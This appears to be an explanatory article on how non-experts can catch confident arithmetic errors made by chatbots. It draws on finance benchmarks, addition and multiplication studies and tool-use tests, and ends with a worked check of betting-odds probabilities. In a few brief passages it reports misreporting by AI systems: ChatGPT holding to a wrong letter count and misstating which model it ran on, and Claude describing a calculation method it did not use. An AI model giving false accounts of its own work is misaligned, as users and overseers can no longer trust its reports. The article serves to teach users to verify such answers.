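# Detecting confident arithmetic errors in language models when the user is not an expert

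## What a confident arithmetic error is, and who is exposed to it

A confident arithmetic error is a wrong number that a language model gives with no sign of doubt or with a high stated probability of being right. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These errors do the most harm to non-experts, meaning users who don't know the subject well enough to tell whether an answer is plausible.

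Suppose a user finds the odds 1.50, 4.20 and 7.00 on the three possible results of a football match and asks a chatbot what chances they imply. The chatbot replies with 62.6%, 23.7% and 13.7%, but the usual method gives 63.6%, 22.7% and 13.6%. The reply is about one percentage point too low for the favourite and about one too high for the middle outcome. It still looks plausible, because the favourite has the largest share, the outsider has the smallest, and the figures sum to exactly 100%. The correct figures sum to 99.9% because of rounding, so a user who judged by the total alone would prefer the wrong set.

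### Three kinds of error

In an arithmetic slip, the formula and the inputs are right but the calculation is wrong. For example, a diner asks a model for an 18% tip on a £64 bill and gets £11.25, when 0.18 × £64 is £11.52. Anyone with a calculator can catch this error if the reply shows the numbers used.

A method error is correct arithmetic applied to the wrong formula or assumption. For example, a shop takes 20% off a £100 coat and then a further 10% off the reduced price. A chatbot adds the discounts, takes 30% off and gives £70. But the second discount applies to £80, so the coat costs £72. Rechecking the chatbot's sum won't reveal the error, because 30% off £100 is £70. Most people know how discounts work, so the shopper can still catch the mistake by applying them in order. To catch a method error in a pension tax charge, most users would have to look up the rule or ask someone who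 knows it.

An input error is a wrong, misread or invented number in a correct calculation. Which?, the British consumer organisation, deliberately included one when it asked chatbots how to invest "my £25k annual ISA allowance". The allowance, a yearly limit on what a saver may pay into tax-free accounts, was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules. If that saver had then asked for equal monthly payments, the answer would have been £2,083, which is £25,000 correctly divided by 12, but the true maximum was £1,667. Looking up the allowance takes no expertise, but a user who supplied the wrong figure may have no reason to doubt it.

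A non-expert therefore needs only the reply and a calculator to detect a slip, and a trustworthy source for the number to detect an input error. Method errors are the hardest to detect because the user has to understand the situation well enough to see that the formula does not fit it.

People made all these mistakes long before chatbots, and spreadsheet researchers have sorted them in a similar way. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) describes a scheme from the 1990s in which Panko and Halverson split wrong numbers into mechanical errors (typing and pointing slips), logic errors and omissions. They also divided logic errors into those that come from misunderstanding the subject, such as accounting, and those that come from misusing mathematics or logic in general. Panko designed a task about a wall that needed no special knowledge, and people still made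 logic errors in it. Some method errors therefore have nothing to do with the subject, and a careful non-expert has a fair chance of finding them.

*Thinking is Bad* (2008) notes that the scheme left out wrong input data because the original research had not looked at that problem. Chatbots often supply the inputs themselves, so a scheme for their errors has to cover wrong inputs. The same paper mentions a limited test in which people's success at finding errors varied with the type of error.

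*Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) recounts that Panko and Halverson also compared the types of error to several poisons, each lethal on its own. Removing every error of one type would still leave enough of the others to ruin the spreadsheet. The comparison also fits language models, since a perfect calculator would correct the diner's tip but not the £70 coat or the £25,000 allowance.

### How a language model comes to write a number

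A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to estimate what text is likely to come next. It works with tokens, each of which may be a short word, part of a longer word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. At each step, the program assigns a probability to every available token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. The "62.6" in the reply about the football match was generated in the same way as the words around it. Models have become good at many calculations done this way, especially when they write out the intermediate steps, but nothing in the process guarantees that the model has divided one number by another.

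Many products also offer code execution, in which the model writes a short program, a computer runs it, and the model reports the result. A few lines of code would be enough for the football odds, and the computer would get the divisions right. But the model would still choose the formula, enter the odds and copy out the answer, so method errors and input errors can remain. The finished paragraph may read the same whether or not the model used code, so the user may not know which happened unless the product displays the code.

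This is why fluent wording says nothing about whether a sum is right. An observation is evidence for a claim only if it turns up more often when the claim is true than when it is false. In terms of odds (here simply the ratio of "right" to "wrong"), the rule is:

odds of being right after reading = odds before reading × (chance of fluent wording if right ÷ chance of fluent wording if wrong)

A current model almost always writes smoothly, whether its answer is right or wrong, so smooth writing should barely change a reader's estimate of whether the answer is right. If nine in ten replies to some type of question are right, a well-written reply still has about a nine in ten chance of being right.

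A confident tone is often better evidence of a correct answer when it comes from a person than from a chatbot, because someone who has lost track of a calculation tends to hesitate or sound vague. A reader who expects the same of a chatbot will trust it too much. Andrew Lo, a professor at MIT, told the university's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, that chatbots give good and bad financial advice with "the same pleasant and convincing affect". A probability that the model states when asked is a different kind of evidence, and its worth depends on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct.

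### What the expert can see

An expert can check the answer against what they already know. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a paper he had written with a colleague on using poetry to talk with communities about environmental change. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study based on poems that people wrote in workshops in Manchester and Bristol. It did not look at memory, and the 27% figure did not appear in it. The summary also gave the wrong year of publication.

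Illingworth recognised the 27% figure as invented only because the paper was his own. Another reader could have judged the summary only by its form. It was well written, and Illingworth remarks that a figure like 27% makes a sentence "feel checked". The figure was strictly an invented fact, with no calculation behind it. It would have become an input error if someone had used it in a calculation, such as an estimate of how much more a class would remember, even if every later step was correct.

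Experts can reject an implausible result at sight, but many wrong results are plausible. A bookmaker would immediately reject 26.6% for the favourite in the football match, but might well accept 62.6%. An expert who only glances at the figure is not much better than a beginner at catching errors of that size, but does know how to recalculate it.

Whether someone is a non-expert depends on the question. Illingworth is an expert on that paper but, like anyone else, a non-expert on most of what people might ask a chatbot. He also finds the tools much better than they were, and invented references have almost stopped appearing in his own use. But he worries that people stop looking for mistakes once mistakes become rare. Psychologists study a closely related problem called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it.

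### How often people meet wrong answers

Personal finance is a useful source of data because so many laypeople bring financial calculations to chatbots. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026), published in September, tested 18 popular models on 121 questions. Saturn, a British company, sells AI software to financial advisers, so it has a commercial interest in how consumer chatbots compare with advisers. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes the design. The questions covered debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions, inheritance tax and retirement planning. Saturn put each question to each model five times to allow for variation between runs, which makes 10,890 answers if every run was complete. An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that the graders required.

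| Answers | Share that failed |
|---|---|
| All questions, average of the 17 current models | 57% |
| Easiest questions (general financial literacy, no calculation) | 46% |
| Hard questions (several parts, interacting tax rules, precise figures) | 88% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid-for models | 49% |
| Best model, Claude Opus 5 (reasoning), all questions | 39% |
| Best model, hard questions | 67% |

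Some models failed 99% of the time on the harder questions, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026). Randall reports from the study that the wrong answers had the same authoritative, fluent tone as the right ones.

The 57% failure rate includes more than wrong sums, since models also failed 46% of the questions that needed no calculation. Randall gives the shares of four types of failure: answers that were incomplete in ways no other category covered (37.1%), answers that left out a required figure, limit or deadline (18.4%), invented rules (6.1%) and outdated guidance (2.3%). Randall gives no share for calculation errors. The four types make up 63.9% of failures, so if Saturn counted each failure once, errors it classed as miscalculation can make up at most the other 36.1%, or about a fifth of all answers. The true figure could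 be far lower, because that remainder also includes other kinds of failure.

The jump to 88% on hard questions probably reflects a mixture of causes, and the published rates cannot show how much of it is due to arithmetic. 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*, presents 88% as the error rate once a question involves multi-step calculation. But Saturn's hard questions also had more parts and more tax rules, and an answer passes only if every required item is right, so length alone makes a question harder to pass. Suppose a model gets each required item right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will then pass a question with six required items about 53% of the time (0.9⁶), and a question with twenty about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The 90% and the item counts are invented, but the results are close to Saturn's actual pass rates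 of 54% and 12%, with no change in the model's reliability on any single item.

Individual failures from the study fit the three kinds of error. Claude Haiku 4.5 misstated a pension tax rule, which could have cost a user £17,500, 金融界 reports, and in a test on student loans a model invented a rule that borrowers may stop repaying once they move abroad. A user who built a budget on either answer would be making a method error that adding up the budget again would not reveal. A test could score arithmetic separately from other errors. Mind Matters' *LLMs Still Cannot be Trusted for Financial Advice* (2025) did so on a small scale, grading wrong analysis and wrong arithmetic separately on twelve finance questions, with models from March 2025.

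Many people are exposed to these errors. Close to a fifth of respondents to an earlier survey by Britain's financial regulator had used AI to help with their money, according to 金融界, while only about 9% of British adults received regulated financial advice. People who cannot afford an adviser are also the most likely to rely on a free model, and the free models did worse. Evidence of actual losses is thinner. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. However, Pearl.com, the platform behind the survey, sells access to human professionals, and the reported losses may just as easily have come from bad investments as from arithmetic errors.

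### Hard mathematics and simple sums

Claude, the model family that supplied both the best model in Saturn's test and the worst of the free ones, has also been used in research mathematics. On 20 November 2026, two months after Saturn's report, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof working with Claude.

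Confidence in the model-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis rests on independent checks, not on trust in the model, so the proof is no reason to trust a model to divide 1 by 4.20, though a user might reasonably think it is. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, rather than as an ordinary paper in English. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result a day later on the grounds that dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent checking programs written in different programming languages had accepted the proof, and two further tools had confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it. That last check guards against a flawless proof of the wrong statement, which is very like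 a method error.

*AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) calls this kind of check far more stringent than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing. The check would have rejected a proof with a faulty step, however well Claude explained it. An ordinary chatbot reply about betting odds usually gets no such check, so the user sees the 62.6% as the model wrote it.

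## Which calculations language models get wrong

Few people will check every number a chatbot gives them, so it helps to know which ones are most likely to be wrong. Researchers have studied this most closely with sums stated without context, such as "What is A + B?". The question supplies both the formula and the inputs, so nearly every wrong answer is an arithmetic error. We can therefore learn little from these results about how often a model chooses the wrong formula or invents a figure.

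### Adding long numbers

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, is the fullest test of simple addition. It gave six language models 100 random problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 problems per model. The two numbers in each problem had the same length, and the prompt was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." The models included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading models in 2025.

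Every model working without code became less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. The marking was lenient, since a reply with several numbers passed if any of them was right. None of the other prompts tested helped much.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better in a second run with code execution, because it usually wrote a short Python script to do the calculation. It still gave some wrong answers, sometimes because it didn't use the tool and sometimes because it copied the tool's answer incorrectly.

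Most of the errors that models made without code came from two mistakes that schoolchildren also make. One is misalignment, where the digits of one number are shifted into the wrong columns before the addition. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but if the second number is shifted one place to the right, the calculation becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456, which gives 5,679,006.

The other mistake is getting a borderline carry wrong. In long addition, a column that reaches 10 passes a 1 to the column on its left. Models get carries wrong most often when a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10. In 10 + 19, the units add up to 9, so the answer is 29, but a model that carries anyway writes 39. In 11 + 19, the units add up to 10, and a model that misses the carry writes 20 instead of 30. People avoid this problem by working from right to left. A language model writes from left to right, so it has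 to choose the tens digit before it has written the units digit. A rough estimate of the units total is usually enough to determine whether to carry, but not when the total is 9 or 10.

Misaligning numbers and carrying incorrectly account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Of these errors, Claude's were mostly in carrying, while the other two models' were mostly misalignments. Some models also produced runaway answers, occasionally thousands of digits long, which anyone would notice. A borderline carry error is much harder to see because it tends to leave most of the digits correct.

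Misalignment of numbers seems to be linked to how a model splits text into tokens. GPT-5's software cuts a long number into groups of three digits starting from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, which leaves no short group at the end. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also appear to use three-digit groups, and when they misaligned numbers, they were most often off by three places. The Gemini models appear to read one digit at a time, and when they misaligned numbers, they were usually off by one place.

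The models that read single digits made more misalignment errors overall, so three-digit groups are not necessarily a bad design. But the pattern means that problems that are harder for a person aren't always harder for a model. GPT-5 might well do better on 60-digit sums than on 59-digit ones, so a correct answer to a harder-looking problem doesn't guarantee a correct answer to an easier one.

### Why many steps are worse than few

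Bie and colleagues found that borderline carries fail more or less independently of one another, like tosses of a heavily weighted coin. If a sum contains n borderline carries and each fails with probability p, then:

chance that the answer is right = (1 − p)ⁿ

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are borderline, so a 75-digit sum has about 15 of them. If a model failed on 2% of borderline carries, it would get such a sum right about 74% of the time (0.98¹⁵).

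To test the formula, the researchers used problems with exactly 15 borderline carries and, for each model, chose the value of p that matched its overall error rate. They then counted how many carries the model got right before its first failure. The counts were close to the prediction for Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, but less close for some others. Several models were less likely to fail at the last borderline carry than the formula predicts.

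The same formula gives a rough estimate of how often any calculation with several steps will be right. If each step is right 99% of the time, a 20-step calculation is right about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). The football odds need about seven steps (three divisions, a total and three more divisions), so they would be right about 93% of the time. A month-by-month repayment table for a 30-year mortgage has at least 360 steps, and even at 99.9% per step the whole table would be right only about 70% of the time.

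These per-step rates are invented, and the formula can be too pessimistic. A model may correct an earlier mistake. Errors may also cluster in a few replies, so that more replies are entirely correct than if the errors were independent. Even so, a user has good reason to trust the last line of a long table less than the result of a single multiplication.

### Wrong answers of about the right size

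Multiplication errors can be hard to spot. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 problems, from one digit times one digit up to three digits times four. The models had to complete a prompt of the form "x × y =" without writing out any working. Qwen3.5-2B, which is far smaller than the models behind the main chatbots, was right 56.4% of the time. Its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%.

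The wrong digits also followed a pattern. Of the 3,542 wrong digits that Qwen3.5-2B wrote in the tens column, 92.7% had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit. Chance would give about 44%, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits share that parity. In the highest columns, most wrong digits were off by exactly one.

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives an example of such an error. Qwen3-8B, a somewhat larger model from the same family, had to calculate 62 × 79 by long multiplication. It wrote the two partial products correctly, 558 and 4,340, but added them up to 4,858 instead of 4,898. Only the tens digit is wrong, a 5 instead of a 9, and both digits are odd. The wrong answer is less than 1% too low, and it is slightly closer than the right answer to the rough estimate 60 × 80 = 4,800.

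People mostly judge a number by its size and first digits, so they miss errors of 1%. A borrower whose monthly payment should be £843 has no reason to question £852. The 62.6% for the favourite in the football match was out by a similar proportion, about 1.6%. In the 62 × 79 example, a reader could find the error in 4,858 by adding 558 and 4,340, but only because the model had shown its working.

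The parity pattern varies too much between models to use as a test. It was much weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B, at 69.5%, and absent in the Llama and Gemma models. The effect of carries is less surprising and probably more general. Accuracy was higher on products with no carries, such as 40 × 22, than on products with several, such as 99 × 55.

### How a model adds

Research on the inner workings of models suggests why their wrong answers are often so close. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. The model used two main paths in parallel, one estimating the total and the other computing the last digit exactly, then combined them to reach 95. A model that combined two such paths badly could produce a number of about the right size, with the right last digit and an error in between, much like 4,858.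 This is only a guess about the Qwen models, since Anthropic studied a different model and a different operation.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe carrying errors more precisely, as "noisy quantisation". They gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems, each adding three 10-digit numbers, and examined the model's internal activity as it wrote each digit. The activity appeared to contain a continuous estimate of the amount carried from the columns to the right. The model then had to quantise this estimate, rounding it down to a whole carry of 0, 1 or 2.

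In 145 + 231 + 322, the hundreds digits add up to 6, and the remaining columns add up to 45 + 31 + 22 = 98, or 0.98 of a hundred. The correct carry is 0, so the answer is 698. But if the model's internal estimate of the 0.98 is slightly too high, say 1.02, the model rounds it down to a carry of 1 and writes 798. In 123 + 392 + 136, the columns to the right of the hundreds add up to 1.51 hundreds, so a small error in the estimate doesn't change the carry.

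The chance of a wrong carry depends on how many standard deviations of noise separate the estimate from the nearest whole number. Wen and colleagues estimated the standard deviation at about 0.05. With that much noise, a true value of 0.98 would be pushed past 1 about a third of the time, while a value of 1.51 would almost never cross a whole number. The actual errors followed this pattern fairly well, with peaks near whole numbers and very few errors halfway between them.

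This agrees with the Google results. When a model adds two numbers, a column total of 9 or 10 puts the amount coming from the right between 0.9 and 1.1, where noise causes the most errors. The two teams used different models and methods, so borderline carries are probably a real weakness of models that add in this way. For multiplication, Bolton and colleagues tried to fit the noise formula to Qwen3.5-2B's two-digit products, but it predicted the errors worse than a flat line did.

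Anthropic also asked Claude how it had worked out 36 + 59. Claude described the method taught in schools, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 carries over, but the researchers had seen a quite different process inside the model. They suggest that a model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written, but has to develop its own way of doing it. On a harder problem, the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. Their tools capture only part of what happens inside a model, so the missing trace doesn't prove that Claude did no calculation. Still, a chatbot's statement that it "calculated" something is weak evidence that it did.

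Written working is still useful even if the model reached its answer in some other way, because a reader can check whether each line follows from the one before it.

### What has changed in newer models

The models in these studies were small or from 2025 or earlier, and they worked without tools except in the one Gemini run with code. The best models of late 2026 are much better at arithmetic. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) compared ten language models on 220 problems on 31 October 2026. The comparison was part of a project to build a small model whose arithmetic is provably exact, which partly explains why some of the sums were 1,000 digits long. The three leading models ran at a high reasoning setting, which lets a model write long working before it answers. Mohsenvand does not mention a calculator or code tool in the set-up.

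The table gives the number of correct answers out of 20 at some of the lengths.

| Model | Sums, 10 digits | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products, 10 digits | Products, 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
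| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 17 | 6 | 0 | 19 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, no written reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 220 problems, GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All their errors were on sums of 300-digit or 1,000-digit numbers. Each model answered all 180 shorter problems correctly, so its error rate on problems of that kind is unlikely to be above about 1.7%. Hardly anyone needs to add 300-digit numbers, so a user of one of these models at a high reasoning setting has little reason to worry about an error in a single everyday sum.

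The few remaining errors were confident. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished every reply well within the allowed length, and their wrong answers had the same form as their right ones. Most of the open models' failures were easier to notice because the model ran out of space before it finished. Gemma 4 31B was an exception, since 46 of its 64 failures were wrong answers in completed replies.

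Part of the improvement comes from the reasoning setting, not only from newer models. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested three slightly older model families on basic number tasks, including arithmetic, comparing decimals and converting between formats. GPT-5.4 scored 76.6% on numbers of ordinary length and 40.2% on longer ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 82.2% to 50.0%. Gemini 3 scored 63.4% on the longer numbers with minimal reasoning and 85.0% with high reasoning, but high reasoning lowered its score on ordinary numbers from 92.5% to 86.4%. The high setting also used about 21 times as many tokens per question, which makes replies slower and more expensive, so developers have a reason not to use it for every question.

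A model's score on bare arithmetic does not reliably predict its score on word problems. GPT-5.4 had the lowest score on Ni's basic tasks but the highest, 96.8%, on a set of school word problems. Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning scored 26.4% on the same problems. Most people's questions to a chatbot are closer to word problems, so a perfect score on long multiplication is limited evidence that a model will answer them correctly. Ni's survey of earlier research also reports that division is the hardest of the four basic operations and that models often drop the minus sign when they subtract a larger number from a smaller one.

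### Whether the product runs code, and which model answers

When code execution is available, the model usually chooses whether to use it, and sometimes chooses wrongly. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) describes a test of models with access to a calculator. Depending on the model, they made the wrong choice on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions, either using the calculator when they didn't need it or not using it when they did. Qwen3-8B mostly made the safer mistake of using the calculator unnecessarily.

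Newer and larger models also skip the calculator. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with awkward numbers, and found that it skipped many calculator calls that would have corrected a wrong answer. On the same problems, access to a calculator corrected 10 of Llama 3.2's answers but made 219 correct ones wrong. These were research tests, so the rates may not hold for consumer apps, but they show that a product that can run code may not have run any for a particular answer.

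Even Mohsenvand's small model, which can add and multiply numbers of any length without error, set up the wrong calculation for about 7% of word problems in conversation.

The user may not know which model is answering, either. In September 2026 a content creator known as Husk posted a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode counted three e's in "seventeen", which has four. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports that ChatGPT spelled the word out letter by letter, still gave three, and kept to that answer each time Husk objected. ChatGPT also told Husk that it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee then explained that voice mode was using an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass hard questions to a stronger model but had not done so. *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that GPT-Live-1 had answered "two" to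 the same question on the day of its release in July.

Mohsenvand's results make it hard to accept Landymore's view that chatbots are as prone as ever to getting simple questions wrong, at least for the strongest models in arithmetic. The video Landymore discusses spread because it was funny, so it can't show how often such errors happen. It is more useful as a warning about products. A voice assistant has to reply within a moment, which leaves little time for reasoning, and its maker may use a weaker model to keep it quick. Asking the chatbot which model it is, or telling it that it is wrong, may not switch the user to a better one.

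### Numbers that can be read in two ways

Models have often given wrong answers to 3.9 − 3.11, which is 0.79, although the numbers are short and the calculation takes only one step. The blog post *LLM arithmetic* argues that the models misread the question rather than miscalculate. In dates and Bible verses, 3.11 comes after 3.9, as if the 9 were 09. Reading the numbers this way turns the subtraction into 3.09 − 3.11, which gives −0.02. As evidence, the post reports that every model tried gave the right answer when the same expression was marked as mathematics with TeX, a notation for typesetting formulas.

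Ni attributes a similar error, the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to how models split numbers into tokens. If a model treats the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers, it compares 11 with 9 and 9.11 seems larger. Both explanations could be partly true. The blog post's test was informal, but if the misreading account is right, this is an input error rather than a slip. The same could happen with other notation that has more than one meaning. For example, 10/11 may be a fraction, a betting price or a date, and 1.500 means one and a half in Britain but fifteen hundred in Germany.

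### Warning signs

A number from a chatbot deserves more suspicion in any of these cases:

- The numbers are long. Small models can fail at two-digit multiplication, while the best reasoning models cope with 100-digit sums.
- The answer depends on many steps, especially if the reply shows only the result.
- The product displays no code or calculator result. A statement such as "I calculated this" is not a substitute.
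- The reply came from a voice mode, a fast mode or a small free model.
- The question contains a number that someone could also read as a date, a version number or a different format, as in 3.9 − 3.11.

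## Turning betting odds into probabilities, and checking the result

Converting the football odds of 1.50, 4.20 and 7.00 into probabilities is a useful test case. Anyone can check the arithmetic exactly, but the inputs are easy to misread and specialists disagree about the method.

### From odds to probabilities

Decimal odds are the total that a winning £1 bet pays back, including the stake. At odds of 1.50, that is £1.50, of which 50p is profit. A bettor who kept placing £1 bets at these odds would break even by winning two in three, because 2/3 × £1.50 = £1. The break-even probability is therefore the reciprocal of the odds, 1 ÷ 1.50, or 66.7%.

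The reciprocals of these three odds happen to be exact twenty-firsts, which makes the calculation easy to follow.

| Outcome | Decimal odds | Reciprocal | Reciprocal ÷ total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 1.50 | 14/21 (0.667) | 14/22 | 63.6% |
| Middle outcome | 4.20 | 5/21 (0.238) | 5/22 | 22.7% |
| Outsider | 7.00 | 3/21 (0.143) | 3/22 | 13.6% |
| Total | | 22/21 (1.048) | 22/22 | 100% |

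The sum of the reciprocals, 22/21 or about 1.048, is the overround. Some writers use the word only for the excess over 1, so "an overround of 4.8%" in a chatbot's answer may be the same result.

Exactly one of the three results will happen, so their true chances must sum to 1. The reciprocals sum to more than 1 because the bookmaker has built in a profit. The economist Karl Whelan sets out the standard account in lecture slides, *Basics of Betting Markets* (Whelan, 2026). A bookmaker estimates the probability p that a bet will win, chooses a profit margin m, and offers decimal odds of

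D = (1 − m) ÷ p

The reciprocal of D is p ÷ (1 − m), which is slightly larger than p. If the margin is the same on every outcome, the reciprocals sum to 1 ÷ (1 − m).

A bettor can see the margin by backing all three results. Stakes of £14 on the favourite, £5 on the middle outcome and £3 on the outsider total £22. Whichever result happens, the bettor gets back £21 (14 × 1.50, 5 × 4.20 or 3 × 7.00) and loses £1. If the overround were below 1, the same plan would guarantee a profit. Cortis shows in *Expected Values and Variances in Bookmaker Payouts* that a bookmaker can prevent this only with odds whose reciprocals sum to at least 1.

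Proportional normalisation removes the excess by dividing each reciprocal by the overround, as in the table's last two columns. The same method works on any set of numbers that should sum to 1, including the probabilities a model gives to possible answers.

For betting odds, the division rests on the assumption that the bookmaker applied the same margin to every outcome. Economists call a market like this strongly efficient. Whelan shows that if the assumption holds, the normalised figures are exactly the probabilities the bookmaker used, though these are estimates and could be wrong.

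### Two checks on the arithmetic

The probabilities should add up to 1, apart from rounding (the sum check). Multiplying each probability by its odds should also give the same number for every outcome (the product check), because p × D = 1 − m by the formula for D. For these odds, that number is 21/22, or about 0.9545.

The product of the odds and the probability of winning is the average amount that a £1 bet pays back, counting the losing bets. This average is easy to misunderstand, even with teaching. When Whelan asked students for the expected payout on a bet at odds of 5, many answered 5, which is the payout only if the bet wins.

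The false answer of 62.6%, 23.7% and 13.7% passes the sum check and fails the product check:

| Outcome | Odds | Correct probability × odds | False probability × odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 1.50 | 0.9545 | 0.939 |
| Middle outcome | 4.20 | 0.9545 | 0.995 |
| Outsider | 7.00 | 0.9545 | 0.959 |

The products won't match exactly if the chatbot has rounded its answer. With the correct percentages rounded to one decimal place, the products are 0.954, 0.953 and 0.952. This rounding can change a product by up to 0.0005 times the odds, which is 0.0035 at odds of 7.00, so these small differences are harmless. The false answer's products differ by 0.056, far more than rounding could cause. At odds of 101, however, rounding alone could change the product by 0.05, so anyone checking a long shot should ask for more decimal places.

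Only one set of probabilities can pass both checks. If multiplying each probability by its decimal odds D always gives the same number c, then each probability is c ÷ D, and the probabilities add up to c times the overround (the sum of the 1 ÷ D values). That total is 1 only if c is 1 ÷ overround, which is proportional normalisation. A user can therefore verify the whole calculation for those odds with three multiplications and one addition, however the model arrived at its answer.

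### Wrong inputs can pass both checks

The checks compare the probabilities with the odds the model used, so they can't show whether those odds were right. In Britain and Ireland, the most likely mistake is confusing decimal and fractional odds. Fractional odds of 4/1 mean a profit of £4 on a £1 bet. The winner gets back £5 including the stake, so the decimal odds are 5.0, not 4.0.

Suppose a tennis favourite is at 1/6, which a chatbot correctly converts to 1.167, and the opponent is at 4/1, which it enters as 4.0 instead of 5.0. It then gives the players chances of 77.4% and 22.6%, when the correct figures are 81.1% and 18.9%. The wrong percentages still sum to 100%, and multiplying each player's probability by their decimal odds gives 0.903 for both. The only other sign of the error is an overround of 1.107 instead of 1.057, which a non-expert would have no reason to question. To catch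 the mistake, the user has to compare the 4.0 with the odds on the original page.

The mistake is easier to detect when a model makes it on every price. The football odds in fractional form are 1/2, 16/5 and 6/1. A model that treated them as decimals would use 0.5, 3.2 and 6.0, whose reciprocals sum to 2.48. Decimal odds below 1 are also impossible in practice, because a winning bettor would get back less than the stake.

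American odds can cause a different error because the sign changes the conversion. Whelan gives the example of a baseball game with Toronto at +104 and Baltimore at −122. The number after a plus sign is the profit on a $100 bet, so +104 is 2.04 in decimal form. The number after a minus sign is the stake needed to make $100 profit, so −122 is 1 + 100/122, or 1.82. A model that read −122 as +122 would get 2.22 for Baltimore. The reciprocals of the two decimal odds would then sum to 0.94, and a total below 1 from a single bookmaker strongly suggests an error.

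A total below 1 can also reveal a missing outcome. If a chatbot leaves out the middle outcome in the football match, the other two reciprocals sum to 0.81. Normalising them gives 82.4% and 17.6%, which sum to 100% and have equal products. But each product is 1.235, which would mean the bookmaker pays back £1.24 on average for every £1 staked. The product check therefore works better if it also requires the common product to be below 1.

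In some bets, more than one outcome can win. If a bookmaker offers odds on each team to finish in the top four of a league, four of those bets will succeed, so the probabilities should sum to 4. A model that scaled them to sum to 1 would make every team's chance about four times too small, and a user who checked for a total of 1 would miss the error. The odds don't show how many outcomes can win, so the user has to know the rules of the bet.

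Whelan's slides contain an error in this calculation. For a match between Tottenham and Aston Villa in January 2026, the odds were 2.625, 3.4 and 2.5. The slide lists the reciprocals as 0.381, 0.294 and 0.250, but the last should be 0.400 (1 ÷ 2.5). The slide's total of 1.075 and its final probabilities are correct, but a reader who added up the printed reciprocals would get an impossible 0.925.

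### The bookmaker's margin and a common mistake

A user may also want to know how much the bookmaker keeps. In the example with stakes of £14, £5 and £3, the bookmaker keeps £1 of the £22 staked, which is 4.5%. The general formula is

margin = 1 − 1 ÷ overround

A common method error is to subtract 1 from the overround instead, which gives 4.8% for the football match. This is the £1 profit divided by the £21 paid out, not by the £22 staked.

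The difference is small here but grows with the overround. An overround of 1.1 means a margin of 9.1%, not 10%, and an overround of 1.5 means 33%, not 50%. At an overround of 2, the wrong formula gives a margin of 100%, which would mean bettors lose everything, but they get back half of what they stake. A non-expert can find the mistake by trying an extreme case like this or by working through a few example stakes.

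Looking up the formula may not help. Whelan, in *How to Calculate the Bookmaker's Profit Margin*, reports that many online guides give the wrong version and many "formal-looking" calculators use it. A user who checks a chatbot's 10% against one of those calculators could get the same answer and feel reassured.

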